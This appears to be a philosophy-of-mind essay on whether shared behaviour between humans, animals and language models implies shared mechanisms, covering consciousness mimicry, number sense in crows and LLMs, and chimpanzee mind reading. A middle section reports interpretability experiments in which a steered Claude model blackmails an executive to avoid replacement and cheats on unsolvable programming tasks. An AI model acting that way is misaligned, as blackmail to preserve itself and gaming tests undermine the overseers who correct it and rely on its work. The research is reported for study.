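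The receiver matters less if the aim is to learn about M. Suppose someone trained a network on human text only to compress files, and nobody read its predictions. The network might not be a mimic by Schwitzgebel and Pober's definition, but its predictions would still match human text because of copying. The match would therefore be equally weak evidence that the network used human mechanisms.

This conclusion removes one reason for thinking that a model is conscious, or has M, but it doesn't show that the model isn't conscious or lacks M. In this respect it is like the razor of silence, which permits us to withhold a claim but not to deny it.

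### The Copernican Argument

Schwitzgebel and Pober take a different view of aliens. They call a being "behaviourally sophisticated" if it is capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, all defined purely as patterns of behaviour. They assume that such beings have evolved, or will evolve, at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. They argue that if only humans and perhaps a few others were conscious, we would be extraordinarily lucky. The Copernican principle in cosmology is that we should not assume we occupy a special place in the universe. They apply it to consciousness and conclude that, without evidence to the contrary, we should not think we are special in being conscious.

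This does not yet show that a particular alien is conscious. They concede that if one in ten sophisticated species were conscious, we would not need much luck to be among them, so they also appeal to simplicity or symmetry. If some of these species are conscious and others are not, we should expect a striking difference between the two groups. When we know of no such difference, we should assume that an alien is conscious. Evidence can override this default, for example if the alien turned out to be solid wood inside.

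Sober suspected that our own case tells us nothing about beings that evolved independently of life on Earth. In terms of his example of coloured balls, he treats humans and aliens as two separate urns. Schwitzgebel and Pober in effect treat them as two draws from one urn containing all sophisticated species. If we don't know what share of these species is conscious, learning that one of them is conscious makes a large share more probable. But the draw may not have been random, because we could hardly have discovered that we were unconscious. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a version of this problem and suggest defining an observer by its behaviour, so that unconscious species would count as observers too.

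Even if the Copernican Argument succeeds, it does not support the shared-mechanism inference. Schwitzgebel and Pober say that they are not inferring the right functional roles or internal structures from the aliens' behaviour. An alien might be conscious because of machinery quite unlike ours, just as a mollusc with a very different brain might be hungry.

Together, the two arguments count against the Parity Principle, the idea that we should apply the same tests to aliens and robots and draw the same conclusions when they perform equally well. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, the default is to assume that someone is greeting you. If a robot designed to mimic people rolls out of a factory and does the same, that default no longer applies, because copying already explains the greeting.

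Schwitzgebel and Pober accept that if the alien and the robot were the same in every respect that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. The Parity Principle concerns what we may believe when we don't know which respects matter, and then an entity's history is evidence. They don't think engineered things are inferior to evolved ones, and would have the same doubts about a living alien that was a consciousness mimic. By the same reasoning, anyone who draws the same conclusion about a monkey and a language model from their equal scores on a test has ignored how each came to get that score.

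### Imitation in children and imitation that needs the real thing

A natural objection is that children also learn by imitation, picking up words, manners and ways of comforting people from those around them, yet we don't dismiss a child's "I'm sad" as mimicry. Schwitzgebel and Pober reply that a child who repeats a new word while looking at the object normally understands that the word refers to it, and says the word because of that understanding. Crying and demands for food are direct signs of unhappiness and hunger.

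Their reply is less convincing for phrases that children learn before they understand them. A toddler may say "thank you" on cue long before feeling grateful. But this fits the argument, since we would not treat the toddler's "thank you" as good evidence of gratitude either. On Sober's account, we also have reason to expect similar mechanisms in children before they copy anything, because children, unlike language models, share ancestors with the people they imitate and learn with the same kind of brain.

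The more serious reply is that a system may have to rebuild what it imitates in order to imitate it well. Schwitzgebel and Pober accept this possibility. If the easiest way to grow a monarch's wing pattern were to make a toxic chemical, a butterfly that copied the pattern would become toxic. They also observe that the obvious way for an evolving creature to act as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. Fewer shortcuts work as the receiver gets better at detecting fakes.

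In the earlier example, a harder test lowers the probability that a system with A would pass. Suppose training aimed at B, but B is so demanding that a model with A would manage it only one time in ten. Changing 0.90 to 0.10 in the first row of the table raises the probability of M from 0.2 to about 0.70. So training for a behaviour makes it worthless as evidence only when some other mechanism could meet the same demand.

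Defenders of this reply have to show that no other mechanism could produce the same behaviour, which is hard for many tasks. People are not very demanding receivers, as Schwitzgebel and Pober point out, and language models sometimes fool them easily. Imitation may also require only a coarse version of the human mechanism. A model that answers questions about its training text must have stored something, but the reversal curse suggests that it can store a fact in a way that lets it recall the fact in only one direction.

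Emotion is a good case for the reply because emotions help explain what people write. A frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a network that represents the customer's frustration should predict the next sentence better. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a research summary from the AI company Anthropic, suggests that it may be natural for models to develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology".

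### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such machinery in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had the model write short stories in which a character feels each one. For each emotion, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or any direct synonym.

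A model's internal activity at a given point in a text is a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged this activity over all the stories about one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one "emotion vector" for each emotion, and they could measure how strongly each vector was active while the model read or wrote other text.

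The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as its wording. When a user reported taking a painkiller and feeling great, the "terrified" vector became more active if the dose rose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, even though only the dose changed. The vectors also had a structure familiar from psychology. The main dimension along which they varied correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant 45 emotions are. The second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or activated an emotion is.

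Sofroniew and colleagues do not find this structure very surprising and expect that a simpler analysis of the words might reveal it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a reason for similar caution about the vectors. It tested new stories about twelve emotions, written under the same ban on naming them, and represented each story by averaging fixed lists of numbers for its words, ignoring their order and context. This crude method identified the right emotion 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. Reading an emotion from a model's activity therefore doesn't show that the model has more than fixed information about individual words.

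The stronger evidence comes from interventions, in which Sofroniew and colleagues "steered" the model by adding a vector to its internal activity or subtracting it. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Vectors that were more active for activities the model already preferred also tended to raise scores more when added (a correlation of 0.85 across 35 vectors).

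In another experiment, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the situation as a test. The table shows how often the model used blackmail. The steering strength was 5 per cent of the typical size of the model's activity.

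| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| none | 22% |
| towards "desperate" | 72% |
| away from "calm" | 66% |
| away from "desperate" | 0% |
| towards "calm" | 0% |

Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the effect did not depend simply on how negative the emotion was. Adding a moderate amount of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model then exposed the affair to the whole company and had nothing left to threaten with.

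The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks that it could not complete without cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent when they subtracted the "desperate" vector to about 70 per cent when they added it, at twice the strength used for the table. In one example, the steered model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate. This is hard to explain if the vector only makes the model use words associated with desperation.

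### What the text seems to have transmitted

Sofroniew and colleagues think that the model largely inherited these representations from its first stage of training, on mostly human text. They compared the model before and after its training as an assistant and found similar patterns of activity across the vectors, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. The later training made vectors such as "brooding" and "gloomy" more active and others, such as "playful", less active. They used the same vectors for both versions, which assumes that each vector kept its meaning.

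If Sofroniew and colleagues are right, learning to predict text gave the model internal states that respond to a situation and affect what it does next, as well as a stock of emotional phrases. A defender of the rebuilding reply can fairly count this as support. But the researchers stress that the mechanisms may be quite different from human emotional circuitry, and that their results do not imply that the model has any subjective experience of emotion. By "functional emotions" they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of an emotional person and depend on representations of emotion concepts.

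They found two differences that matter for identifying M. First, the vectors mostly tracked whatever emotion was relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The researchers searched for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one, though their methods could have missed it. The model could also recover an emotion from earlier text when needed. Second, the same vectors represented the emotions of the assistant, the user and characters in a story, but people normally experience their emotions from a single point of view.

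Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that even "functional emotions" is too strong a term. Fear narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they count these changes as part of the emotion. They see no comparable reorganisation of a model's processing, and their objection is not that it lacks a body or feelings. They add that brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so a single stable vector for fear looks to them more like a learned concept than an instance of fear. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) also interprets the study as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions.

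Their point about variable brain activity is weaker, since an average over 1,200 stories would hide a lot of variation between stories. Their point about reorganisation is stronger, but the steering experiments mostly measured what the model chose and wrote. They do not settle whether a vector such as "desperate" also changes which parts of a text the model attends to, though researchers could measure this.

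Premise 2 of the shared-mechanism inference, that M produces B in humans, is also a problem here because people produce emotional text in at least two ways. Someone who writes a desperate letter may be desperate, or may be a calm novelist writing it for a character and relying on knowledge of how desperate people think and act. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about a character, and their results fit this comparison well. A novelist's knowledge applies equally to every character, and the novelist uses it when it is relevant to the story. If training transmitted a human mechanism, it was more likely the one people use to understand emotions than the emotions themselves.

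It is uncertain whether people and the model follow the same procedure. The researchers compared the model's vectors with people's ratings of emotions, not with what happens in people as they read or write fiction. The comparison shows that people and the model organise emotions similarly, but they could still use different steps to get from a situation to a prediction.

One could test how much of the mechanism comes from human text by changing the text a model is trained on. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that developers might train models on more examples of people coping well with adversity. If steering such a model towards "desperate" no longer made it cheat, that would be good evidence that the link between desperation and cheating came from human text. A person who had read only such examples might still cut corners when desperate, because human desperation does not come from reading.

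## Separate origins that may lead to the same mechanism

Dolphins descend from land mammals, but they have much the same streamlined shape as sharks, because few shapes let a large animal swim fast. Biologists call this convergence, and it may occur in mental procedures too. If only a few procedures can do a task well, humans, animals and language models might arrive at the same one without inheriting or copying it.

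When a behaviour evolved separately, as with the slave-making ants, a shared mechanism requires as many evolutionary changes as different mechanisms do, so counting changes favours neither. Support for a shared mechanism has to come from the task itself, which may have few other solutions.

### Laplace's rule

Suppose nobody knows how often a system that develops the behaviour arrives at M. Call this unknown share θ. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect if every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally probable at the start. If there have been n separate origins and s of them led to M, the probability that the next one leads to M is

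(s + 1)/(n + 2)

Before any origins are observed, this probability is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 after one origin with M and to 3/4 after two, because an origin with M is more likely when θ is high. After one such origin, each value of θ has a weight proportional to θ, so the average value is ∫θ² dθ / ∫θ dθ = (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. After two, the weight is proportional to θ², and the average is (1/4)/(1/3) = 3/4.

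Humans and monkeys count as one origin if they inherited the trait from a common ancestor. Finding M in both then gives a probability of 2/3 that the next separate origin also led to M, instead of the 3/4 that two separate origins would give.

These figures also depend on M and A being the only possibilities. If there are ten possible mechanisms and nothing favours any of them, the formula becomes (s + 1)/(n + 10). The probability of M then starts at 1/10 and rises to 2/11 after one origin that led to M and 1/4 after two. The human case is still evidence for M, but M remains improbable.

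At the other extreme, suppose someone proved that M is the only procedure that works. We should then expect M in any system that can do the task, even if no human had ever used it. Under a constraint this strict, the answer to Sober's absolute question can be yes while the answer to his incremental question is no. The human case helps only while we are unsure how strict the constraint is.

### Whether all the origins belong to one process

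Sober holds that nothing justifies extrapolating from our own case to others unless the cases have common causes. Laplace's rule seems to extrapolate without them, since it treats one origin as evidence about another, unrelated origin.

The two can be reconciled, because tosses of one bent coin, like draws from one urn, can be informative about each other although neither affects the other. The tosses are connected by the coin's bend, and separate origins of a behaviour would have to be connected by the demands of the task. These demands are not a past event, so they are not a common cause in the usual sense, but they can still make one origin informative about another. Sober is right that the inference needs a connection, and a shared constraint can provide one.

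Laplace's rule therefore assumes that all the origins are draws from one process, with the same θ. That is fairly plausible for two lineages of vertebrates, because both have brains made of neurons that need energy, and both learn about the world through their senses.

It is much less plausible that a language model would independently arrive at the same mechanism as a brain. The network doesn't have to grow from a single cell or react to a predator within a second. It can also use every word of its prompt at each step, which no human reader can do. A procedure that is impractical for a brain may be practical for a network, and the reverse may also be true. Because the model learned from human text, some of the resemblance may also have been copied rather than arisen independently.

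Suppose we give a probability of 0.3 to brains and networks belonging to one process, and think M and A equally probable in a network if they don't. Finding M in one origin then raises the probability of M in the network only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55. Finding M in several language models wouldn't count as several origins, because developers train models of similar design on overlapping text.

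### Crows and primates

Crows and parrots do as well as apes on many tests of planning and tool use, although their brains weigh only 1 to 25 grams, compared with about 400 for a chimpanzee, according to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*. These birds last shared an ancestor with primates more than 300 million years ago, and *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates* treats the similar performance as convergent evolution.

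The primate cortex has six layers. *Format-dependent and format-independent representation of sequential and simultaneous numerosity* (Ditz and Nieder, 2020) describes the architecture of the bird endbrain as "radically different". According to the *NSF Workshop Report*, birds have the equivalent cells in dense clusters, although their sensory areas also show signs of cortex-like layers and columns.

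Estimating numbers is one of the few abilities that researchers have tested in nearly the same way in humans, monkeys and crows. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (Nieder, 2020) brings the results together. The subject sees some dots, waits briefly, then sees another display and responds only if it has the same number of dots. The experimenters varied the size and density of the dots so that subjects could not use these to find the answer, and they showed the displays too briefly for people to count.

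The table gives the average Weber fraction, which is the smallest difference the subject can detect, relative to the number itself. A lower fraction means greater precision.

| Test | 20 humans | 2 macaques | 2 crows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 dots shown together | not tested | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 4 to 30 dots shown together | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| 1 to 4 dots shown one after another | not tested | 0.31 | 0.59 |

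Humans and macaques were equally precise. The crows did worse, scoring 1.42, partly because their test was easier. The wrong answers were so far from the right one that the crows didn't need to be precise. All three species confused neighbouring numbers most often, and confused them more as the numbers grew.

Recordings from single neurons show a similar pattern. Some cells in the human medial temporal lobe, the frontal and parietal cortex of monkeys, and a region of the crow's endbrain respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. A cell that responds most strongly to four dots also responds to three and five, but less strongly. Cells tuned to larger numbers respond to a wider range, and their responses are symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps stand for equal ratios.

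In *Number selective sensorimotor neurons in the crow*, Kirschhock and Nieder (2022) trained crows to peck as many times as a display indicated. Before a crow started pecking, the activity of groups of its neurons predicted whether it would peck too few or too many times.

Nieder concludes that primates and crows use the same approximate number system. That is reasonable if the system is a procedure that represents numbers as noisy magnitudes on a compressed scale, using cells that each respond most to a particular number. The conclusion would be false if it meant that primate and crow brains are laid out the same way.

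Crows are a less clear case of a second origin. *The Sense of Number in Fish* suggests that mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish probably share a basic mechanism for number. If they inherited it from a common ancestor, then humans, monkeys and crows count as one origin, and Laplace's rule still gives 2/3. *Canine sense of quantity* says it is unclear whether the neural mechanism is the same across species. Birds could also have kept an ancient ability while their brains changed.

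*Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* lists four features that birds and mammals evolved separately and that may be "hard-to-replace" in complex cognition. They include dense connections from dopamine-releasing cells and a region that works like the mammalian prefrontal cortex. But two lineages are a small sample, and both inherited neurons and chemical signals from an early vertebrate. A system with none of those parts may easily do without the four features, even if they are hard to replace in animals.

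### Why a compressed scale might be common

A theory called efficient coding gives a reason to expect a logarithmic scale in many systems. Suppose a system has a limited number of internal states for representing quantities, and encounters small quantities more often than large ones, with a frequency proportional to one divided by the quantity's size. It then encounters quantities between 1 and 10 as often as quantities between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, so it does best to give each range the same number of states. Using the same number of states for equal ratios produces a logarithmic scale, which would explain why errors depend on the ratio between quantities.

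The argument from convergence depends on constraints like this one, which applies to any system with limited capacity and the right kind of experience, whether or not it has neurons. But this constraint limits only how the system represents quantities, not how it compares them.

Cacioli tested the theory on three language models with seven to eight billion weights, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into simple sentences and measured how much each model's internal activity differed between each pair of numbers. In the later layers of all three models, the ratio between two numbers predicted this difference better than the gap between them did. At Llama's best layers, the ratio accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation, and the gap for 14 to 32 per cent.

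The models' answers were less uniform. They had to choose the larger of two quantities written in different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 75 per cent of the time when one quantity was 5 per cent larger than the other, and 89 per cent when it was three times as large. Llama's Weber fraction was about 0.20 and Qwen's about 0.18. Both are within the 0.10 to 0.25 that Cacioli gives for humans, though the uncertainty around both figures extends well beyond that range. Mistral's was 0.53, and its accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Mistral also did no better than chance when choosing between two numerals such as 47 and 83, so a model can have the compressed scale without being able to use it for comparison.

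An intervention by Cacioli supported the same conclusion. It pushed Llama's internal activity in the direction that tracks the size of a number. In an early layer, this shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as a push in a random direction. In a later layer, where the compressed scale was much clearer, the push had little more effect than a random one. The later layers may use magnitude in some way that pushing in a single direction cannot reveal. Still, the intervention is weaker evidence than the crow recordings, in which the activity of number cells predicted the bird's errors.

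### How language models compare written quantities

The models tested in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation. A system that relied on a noisy sense of magnitude would sometimes confuse 570 with 580. People rarely make this mistake either, but they take longer to pick the larger of two digits when the digits are close in value, as psychologists have known since the 1960s. Accuracy alone therefore can't show whether a model compares numerals as people do.

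When asked which of two numbers was larger, with one written in scientific notation (5.7 × 10² against 580, for example), seven models with seven to eight billion weights were right only 50 to 70 per cent of the time. Two of them almost always chose the second number. OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1 was right 94 per cent of the time, and made more mistakes when the numbers were close. Yuchi and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to identify the larger number from the smaller models' internal activity. It was right more than 90 per cent of the time, so the models had the information but often failed to use it.

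*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* examined the procedure more directly by testing seven Qwen and Olmo models, with 4 to 32 billion weights, on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. A model that converted both to a common scale would compare 1.1 m with 1.2 m. A model could instead combine two cues, the larger number, which favours 110 cm, and the larger unit, which favours 1.2 m.

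All the models made more errors as the true sizes got closer, which is the familiar pattern. The researchers then tested what best predicted how strongly a model preferred one answer. The table shows the share of the variation in that preference that each account predicted for one four-billion-weight Qwen model. In the close comparisons, the quantities differed by a factor of less than about 1.6.

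| What predicts the model's preference | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| the true difference in size | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| both quantities on a common scale | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The column for close comparisons matters most because a model that compared noisy magnitudes would have largely random preferences there. Instead, two crude cues predicted most of the model's preferences. Altering the internal activity that corresponded to these cues also shifted its answers in the expected direction.

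This is good evidence that these models do not simply convert both quantities to magnitudes and compare them. Consistent with this, Cacioli found that the internal scale did not carry over from one unit to another. The models represented "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" as different points, and Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations or distances in mixed units.

The human side of the comparison is less certain. The best evidence for the approximate number system in people and monkeys comes from dots, whereas the models read words and numerals. People in a hurry might also be misled by the 110 in "110 cm", but the study of units did not test people. If people use the same cues as the models, the two may share a procedure for written quantities, but it would differ from the one people share with monkeys.

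### Judging the distance between years

Li, Yao and colleagues report a similar pattern for time in *The Other Mind*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gave a million ratings per model.

They compared three formulas for the distance between two years. The first treated the years as plain numbers and compared their logarithms. The second counted the digits that must change to turn one year into the other. The third took the logarithm of each year's distance from 2025, then the difference between the two logarithms, or their sum if the years fall on opposite sides of 2025. By this third formula, 1525 and 1625 are closer together than 2005 and 2015, because the ratio of 500 years to 400 is 1.25, while the ratio of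 20 years to 10 is 2.

The third formula fitted the ratings best in most of the models, and the pattern was clearest in the larger ones. When the researchers called the same numerals "numbers" instead of "years", the first formula usually fitted best, so the models did not treat years merely as four-digit numbers.

The researchers chose 2025 themselves. They explain that letting the formula determine the reference year generally gave results they could not interpret. They also used a separate method to find the years that each model distinguished most sharply, which gave 2010 for the largest Llama, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for the largest Qwen and 2024 for GPT-4o. These results support a reference point in the recent past better than they support 2025 in particular.

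Li and colleagues found that, in the ten models whose internals they could examine, roughly 1 per cent of the artificial neurons in certain layers responded more to a numeral labelled as a year than to the same numeral labelled as a number. In the larger models, these neurons' average activity was lowest for years near the present and rose with the logarithm of a year's distance from the present. In one layer of the largest Qwen model, this relation accounted for 76 per cent of the variation for past years.

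The researchers compare this to coding in biological brains. The resemblance is real but coarse. Each number cell in monkeys and crows responds most strongly to a particular number, whereas the models' curve is an average over a thousand artificial neurons. That average could rise smoothly even if no single neuron behaved like a number cell. The researchers also compare the models' ratings with formulas, not with people's ratings of the same years.

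For both numbers and years, the models resemble brains in representing quantities on a scale that is finer at one end than at the other. This similarity goes beyond doing the same task, since a system could represent quantities on an even scale. But the representation is only part of a procedure, and in the one case where researchers tested the comparison step in detail, the models seemed to use a different method from brains.

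### Whether the pattern is already in the text

The compressed scale might come from the training text rather than from any general constraint on solutions. For numbers, this depends partly on how often each one appears. Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers in 500,000 web documents and found that a number's frequency was inversely proportional to its value raised to the power 0.77. A power of 1 is the ideal case for efficient coding, but any power from 0.5 to 1.5 should produce a roughly logarithmic scale.

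Word frequency alone does not produce the pattern, so this explanation cannot be reduced to the models separating common words from rare ones. Cacioli tested this with 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers. The models arranged the nouns by meaning, not by frequency, and the nouns showed no comparable scale.

Efficient coding remains a good candidate, but the evidence for it is correlational. Cacioli points out that nobody in this study changed how often small and large numbers appear in the training text and then retrained a model. If a model trained on text with as many large numbers as small ones still had a logarithmic scale, the frequencies could not be the reason.

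Even if efficient coding is right, the models' behaviour may not have a separate origin, because people decide which numbers appear in the text that models learn from. People may write "three" more often than "eighty-seven" because small groups are more common in the world, in which case brains and models have adapted to the same fact. But they may also do so because their own sense of number is sharper for small quantities, in which case the models' behaviour would derive partly from the human mechanism.

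The training text explains more when models compare years. Li and colleagues examined three embedding models, which turn a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and do not answer questions. These models already placed years in the distant past and future close together, and future years especially so. The chat models also rated future years as more alike than past ones. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because text describes few distinct events in, say, 2310 and 2340. A model could learn this from what people have written without having any sense of time. However, embedding models are also trained networks, so this result does not cleanly separate the effect of the text from the effect of training.

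### The claim that networks and brains converge in general

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks approach one shared representation of reality as they grow larger, whatever their design or the kind of data they learn from. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) report evidence on both sides in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They examined how four models, from the old BERT and GPT-2 to a version of Qwen specialised in mathematics, represented the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about things such as quantity, arithmetic and order. The numbers' relative positions hardly changed from task to task. The average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when the researchers shuffled the numbers.

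In these models, numbers close in value or in ratio also had more similar representations. Hu and colleagues compare this similarity to the time people take to tell such numbers apart. This treats similarity inside a network as a stand-in for reaction time, which is valid only if the procedure for comparing numbers uses that similarity.

But the models kept "3" and "three" in separate regions, which Hu and colleagues regard as contrary to the Platonic hypothesis. They think the representations instead share the relations between numbers. This weaker claim is easier to accept but less surprising, because any system that has learned the order of nine numbers will have some of the same relations among them.

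Hammond (2026) argues in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously* that learning is compression and that, as with packing a suitcase, there are only a few ways to do it well. If brains and neural networks both compress well and both favour simple solutions, they should arrive at similar ones. He adds that models learn from human text, and the best way to predict that text may be to reproduce the brain processes that generated it.

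Hammond cites several studies in support. In 2022 Goldstein and colleagues recorded from the exposed surface of the brain in epilepsy patients, and Hammond takes their results to show that the brain and language models share specific computational mechanisms. A 2025 model called TopoLM was trained in the ordinary way, but with an added requirement that nearby units behave similarly. It developed clusters like those in the language areas of the cortex. Hammond acknowledges that many correlations between brains and models may be spurious, and says he chose studies that avoid this problem. Even a sound correlation is open to Guest and Martin's objection that a match does not show that the model does what the brain does.

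Besides efficiency, the suitcase argument requires that brains and networks pack the same things under the same limits, and that there are very few good solutions. The chemistry of life shows that an excellent solution can be one of many. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, report that the set of twenty amino acids used by life on Earth is nearly optimal in certain respects, but that a partial search found thousands of other sets also optimal in those respects.

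They also note that the more precisely one specifies a property, the fewer kinds of material can have it. Similarly, many separate systems may converge on a compressed scale for numbers, but far fewer will converge on one with the same noise, kinds of cell and way of comparing numbers. Hammond reasons from similar representations, and expects networks facing similar problems to develop something that has the function of consciousness. The evidence from numbers supports convergence on a coarse feature, but he needs convergence on a much more detailed one.

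Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, makes a narrower claim on Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. He thinks that humans and language models are "cognitive cousins" because both learn by prediction, and that many principles of human thought follow from learning in this way. His evidence is a set of odd effects that psychologists had described in people long before language models existed:

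- Readers stumble over "The horse raced past the barn fell", because they take "raced" as the main verb until they reach "fell".
- People who recall a list do best on the first and last words, and one word tends to bring to mind the word that followed it.
- A green L stands out at once among red Ls, but takes longer to find among red Ls and green Ts.

Sripada reports that language models show the first two effects and that models that also process images show the third. Psychologists know something about the mechanisms behind these effects in people, so he takes the parallels as a sign of similar mechanisms in the models.

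The sentence about the horse is the best case for a shared mechanism. Any system that interprets a sentence word by word has to commit to a reading before the end, and will sometimes have to revise it. This constraint probably leads people and models to share a coarse procedure. The list effects are less convincing. A person has to retrieve the words from memory, while a model still has the whole list in its prompt, so the same pattern of successes may have different causes.

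Carroll had been impressed by evidence that models behave unlike people, such as models that could not count the Rs in "strawberry". Sripada replies that models receive text in pieces larger than a letter, so this failure reflects their input and not how they reason. This explanation is fair because everyone knew about the input beforehand, so Guest and Martin's complaint that researchers explain away failures while counting successes does not apply here. The difference in input also means that models and people do not face quite the same task. Sripada says that adding up similarities and differences in behaviour will not settle the matter, and that researchers have to look at the mechanisms.

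## Reading other minds: one mechanism or many learned rules

People often predict what others will do from what those others can see, know or believe. Psychologists call this mind reading, or theory of mind, and have looked for it in children, apes, dogs and language models. Researchers on both sides of the debate about chimpanzees appeal to parsimony. Some argue that a single ability to think about minds explains many results. Their opponents argue that a chimpanzee that has learned how others behave doesn't also need to think about their minds.

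### Hiding a reach from a competitor

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) conceal visual and auditory information from others*, Melis, Call and Tomasello (2006) had chimpanzees compete for food with a human in a booth. The human had a piece of food on each side and could pull either piece out of reach. In the first experiment, a chimpanzee could approach either side unseen but then had to reach for the food through a tunnel, which was clear on one side and opaque on the other. The chimpanzees reached through the opaque tunnel more often.

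In the second experiment, both tunnels were clear and the human was looking away, but one tunnel had a noisy door and the other a silent one. If she heard a door open, she looked up and took the food. The chimpanzees preferred the silent door.

Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, report details that make these results harder to dismiss. In the tunnel experiment, barriers hid the human from the chimpanzees, so they could not react to the direction of her eyes. The animals had learned about the doors in a different setting. They preferred the silent door from the first trials, before losing food in the experiment could have taught them to avoid noise.

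### An extra step or extra rules

Sober describes the two explanations as chains of causes, which Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets out as follows:

- mind reading: the competitor's behaviour → the chimpanzee's beliefs about that behaviour → its beliefs about the competitor's mind → its choice
- behaviour reading: the competitor's behaviour → the chimpanzee's beliefs about that behaviour → its choice

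Behaviour reading leaves out one step of mind reading, which is inferring a mental state. Povinelli and Vonk argue that the data don't require this step. Nobody can observe a mind directly, so a mind reader has to start from the same postures, faces and barriers as a behaviour reader, and has to know what usually follows from them. This is the razor of silence, which gives a reason not to assert that chimpanzees read minds, but no reason to deny it.

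Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess anything remotely resembling ...*, defend the same kind of explanation. The chimpanzees may have learned that stealing usually succeeds when they are out of another's line of sight, and also when they are quiet. A behaviour reader of this kind is still complex, because it remembers specific behaviours, notices general patterns in them and uses those patterns to work out what others will probably do.

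In *Do chimpanzees know what others see – or only where they look?*, Tomasello and Call (2006) reply that such rules explain the results in a patchy, ad hoc way. They add that there is rarely concrete evidence that the animals have had the experiences needed to learn the rules.

*Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment that shows how the rules can multiply. Subordinate chimpanzees avoid food that a dominant has seen, perhaps by following the rule "avoid any food a rival has ever looked at". Kaminski and colleagues tested this by having two chimpanzees take turns choosing from three buckets. Both saw one piece of food go into a bucket, but only the subject saw where a second piece went. When the competitor chose first, out of the subject's sight, the subject avoided the piece they had both seen, which was probably gone. When the subject chose first, either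 piece was a reasonable choice. The review concludes that the simple rule fails. A defender of behaviour reading could add a rule about rivals who have already had a turn, but would need another rule for the next experiment.

Call and Tomasello also point to imitation. Six chimpanzees raised by humans watched a person operate a device in an odd way, such as turning on a light with his foot. They often copied him if his hands had been free, but mostly used their own hands if he had been carrying a heavy bucket. Call and Tomasello argue that rules for predicting what someone will do would not help a chimpanzee decide what to copy. One could invent a rule for copying too, such as "ignore odd actions by people with full hands", but it is hard to see how a chimpanzee would have learned it.

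Whether one mechanism or many learned rules is the simpler explanation depends on how much data there is to explain. The psychologist Andrew Whiten proposed looking for an "intervening variable", a single internal state that connects many cues to many responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016) considers his proposal the closest thing to common ground in the dispute. If every cue affects every response, an explanation without this state needs a separate rule for each pair of cue and response, while an explanation with it needs only one link for each cue and one for each response.

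| Cues | Responses | Separate rules | Links through one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 8 |

An intermediate state adds a link when there is only one cue and one response, but with four of each it reduces the links from sixteen to eight. However, the state itself may be more complicated than any of the rules it replaces.

### Sober's test of correlations

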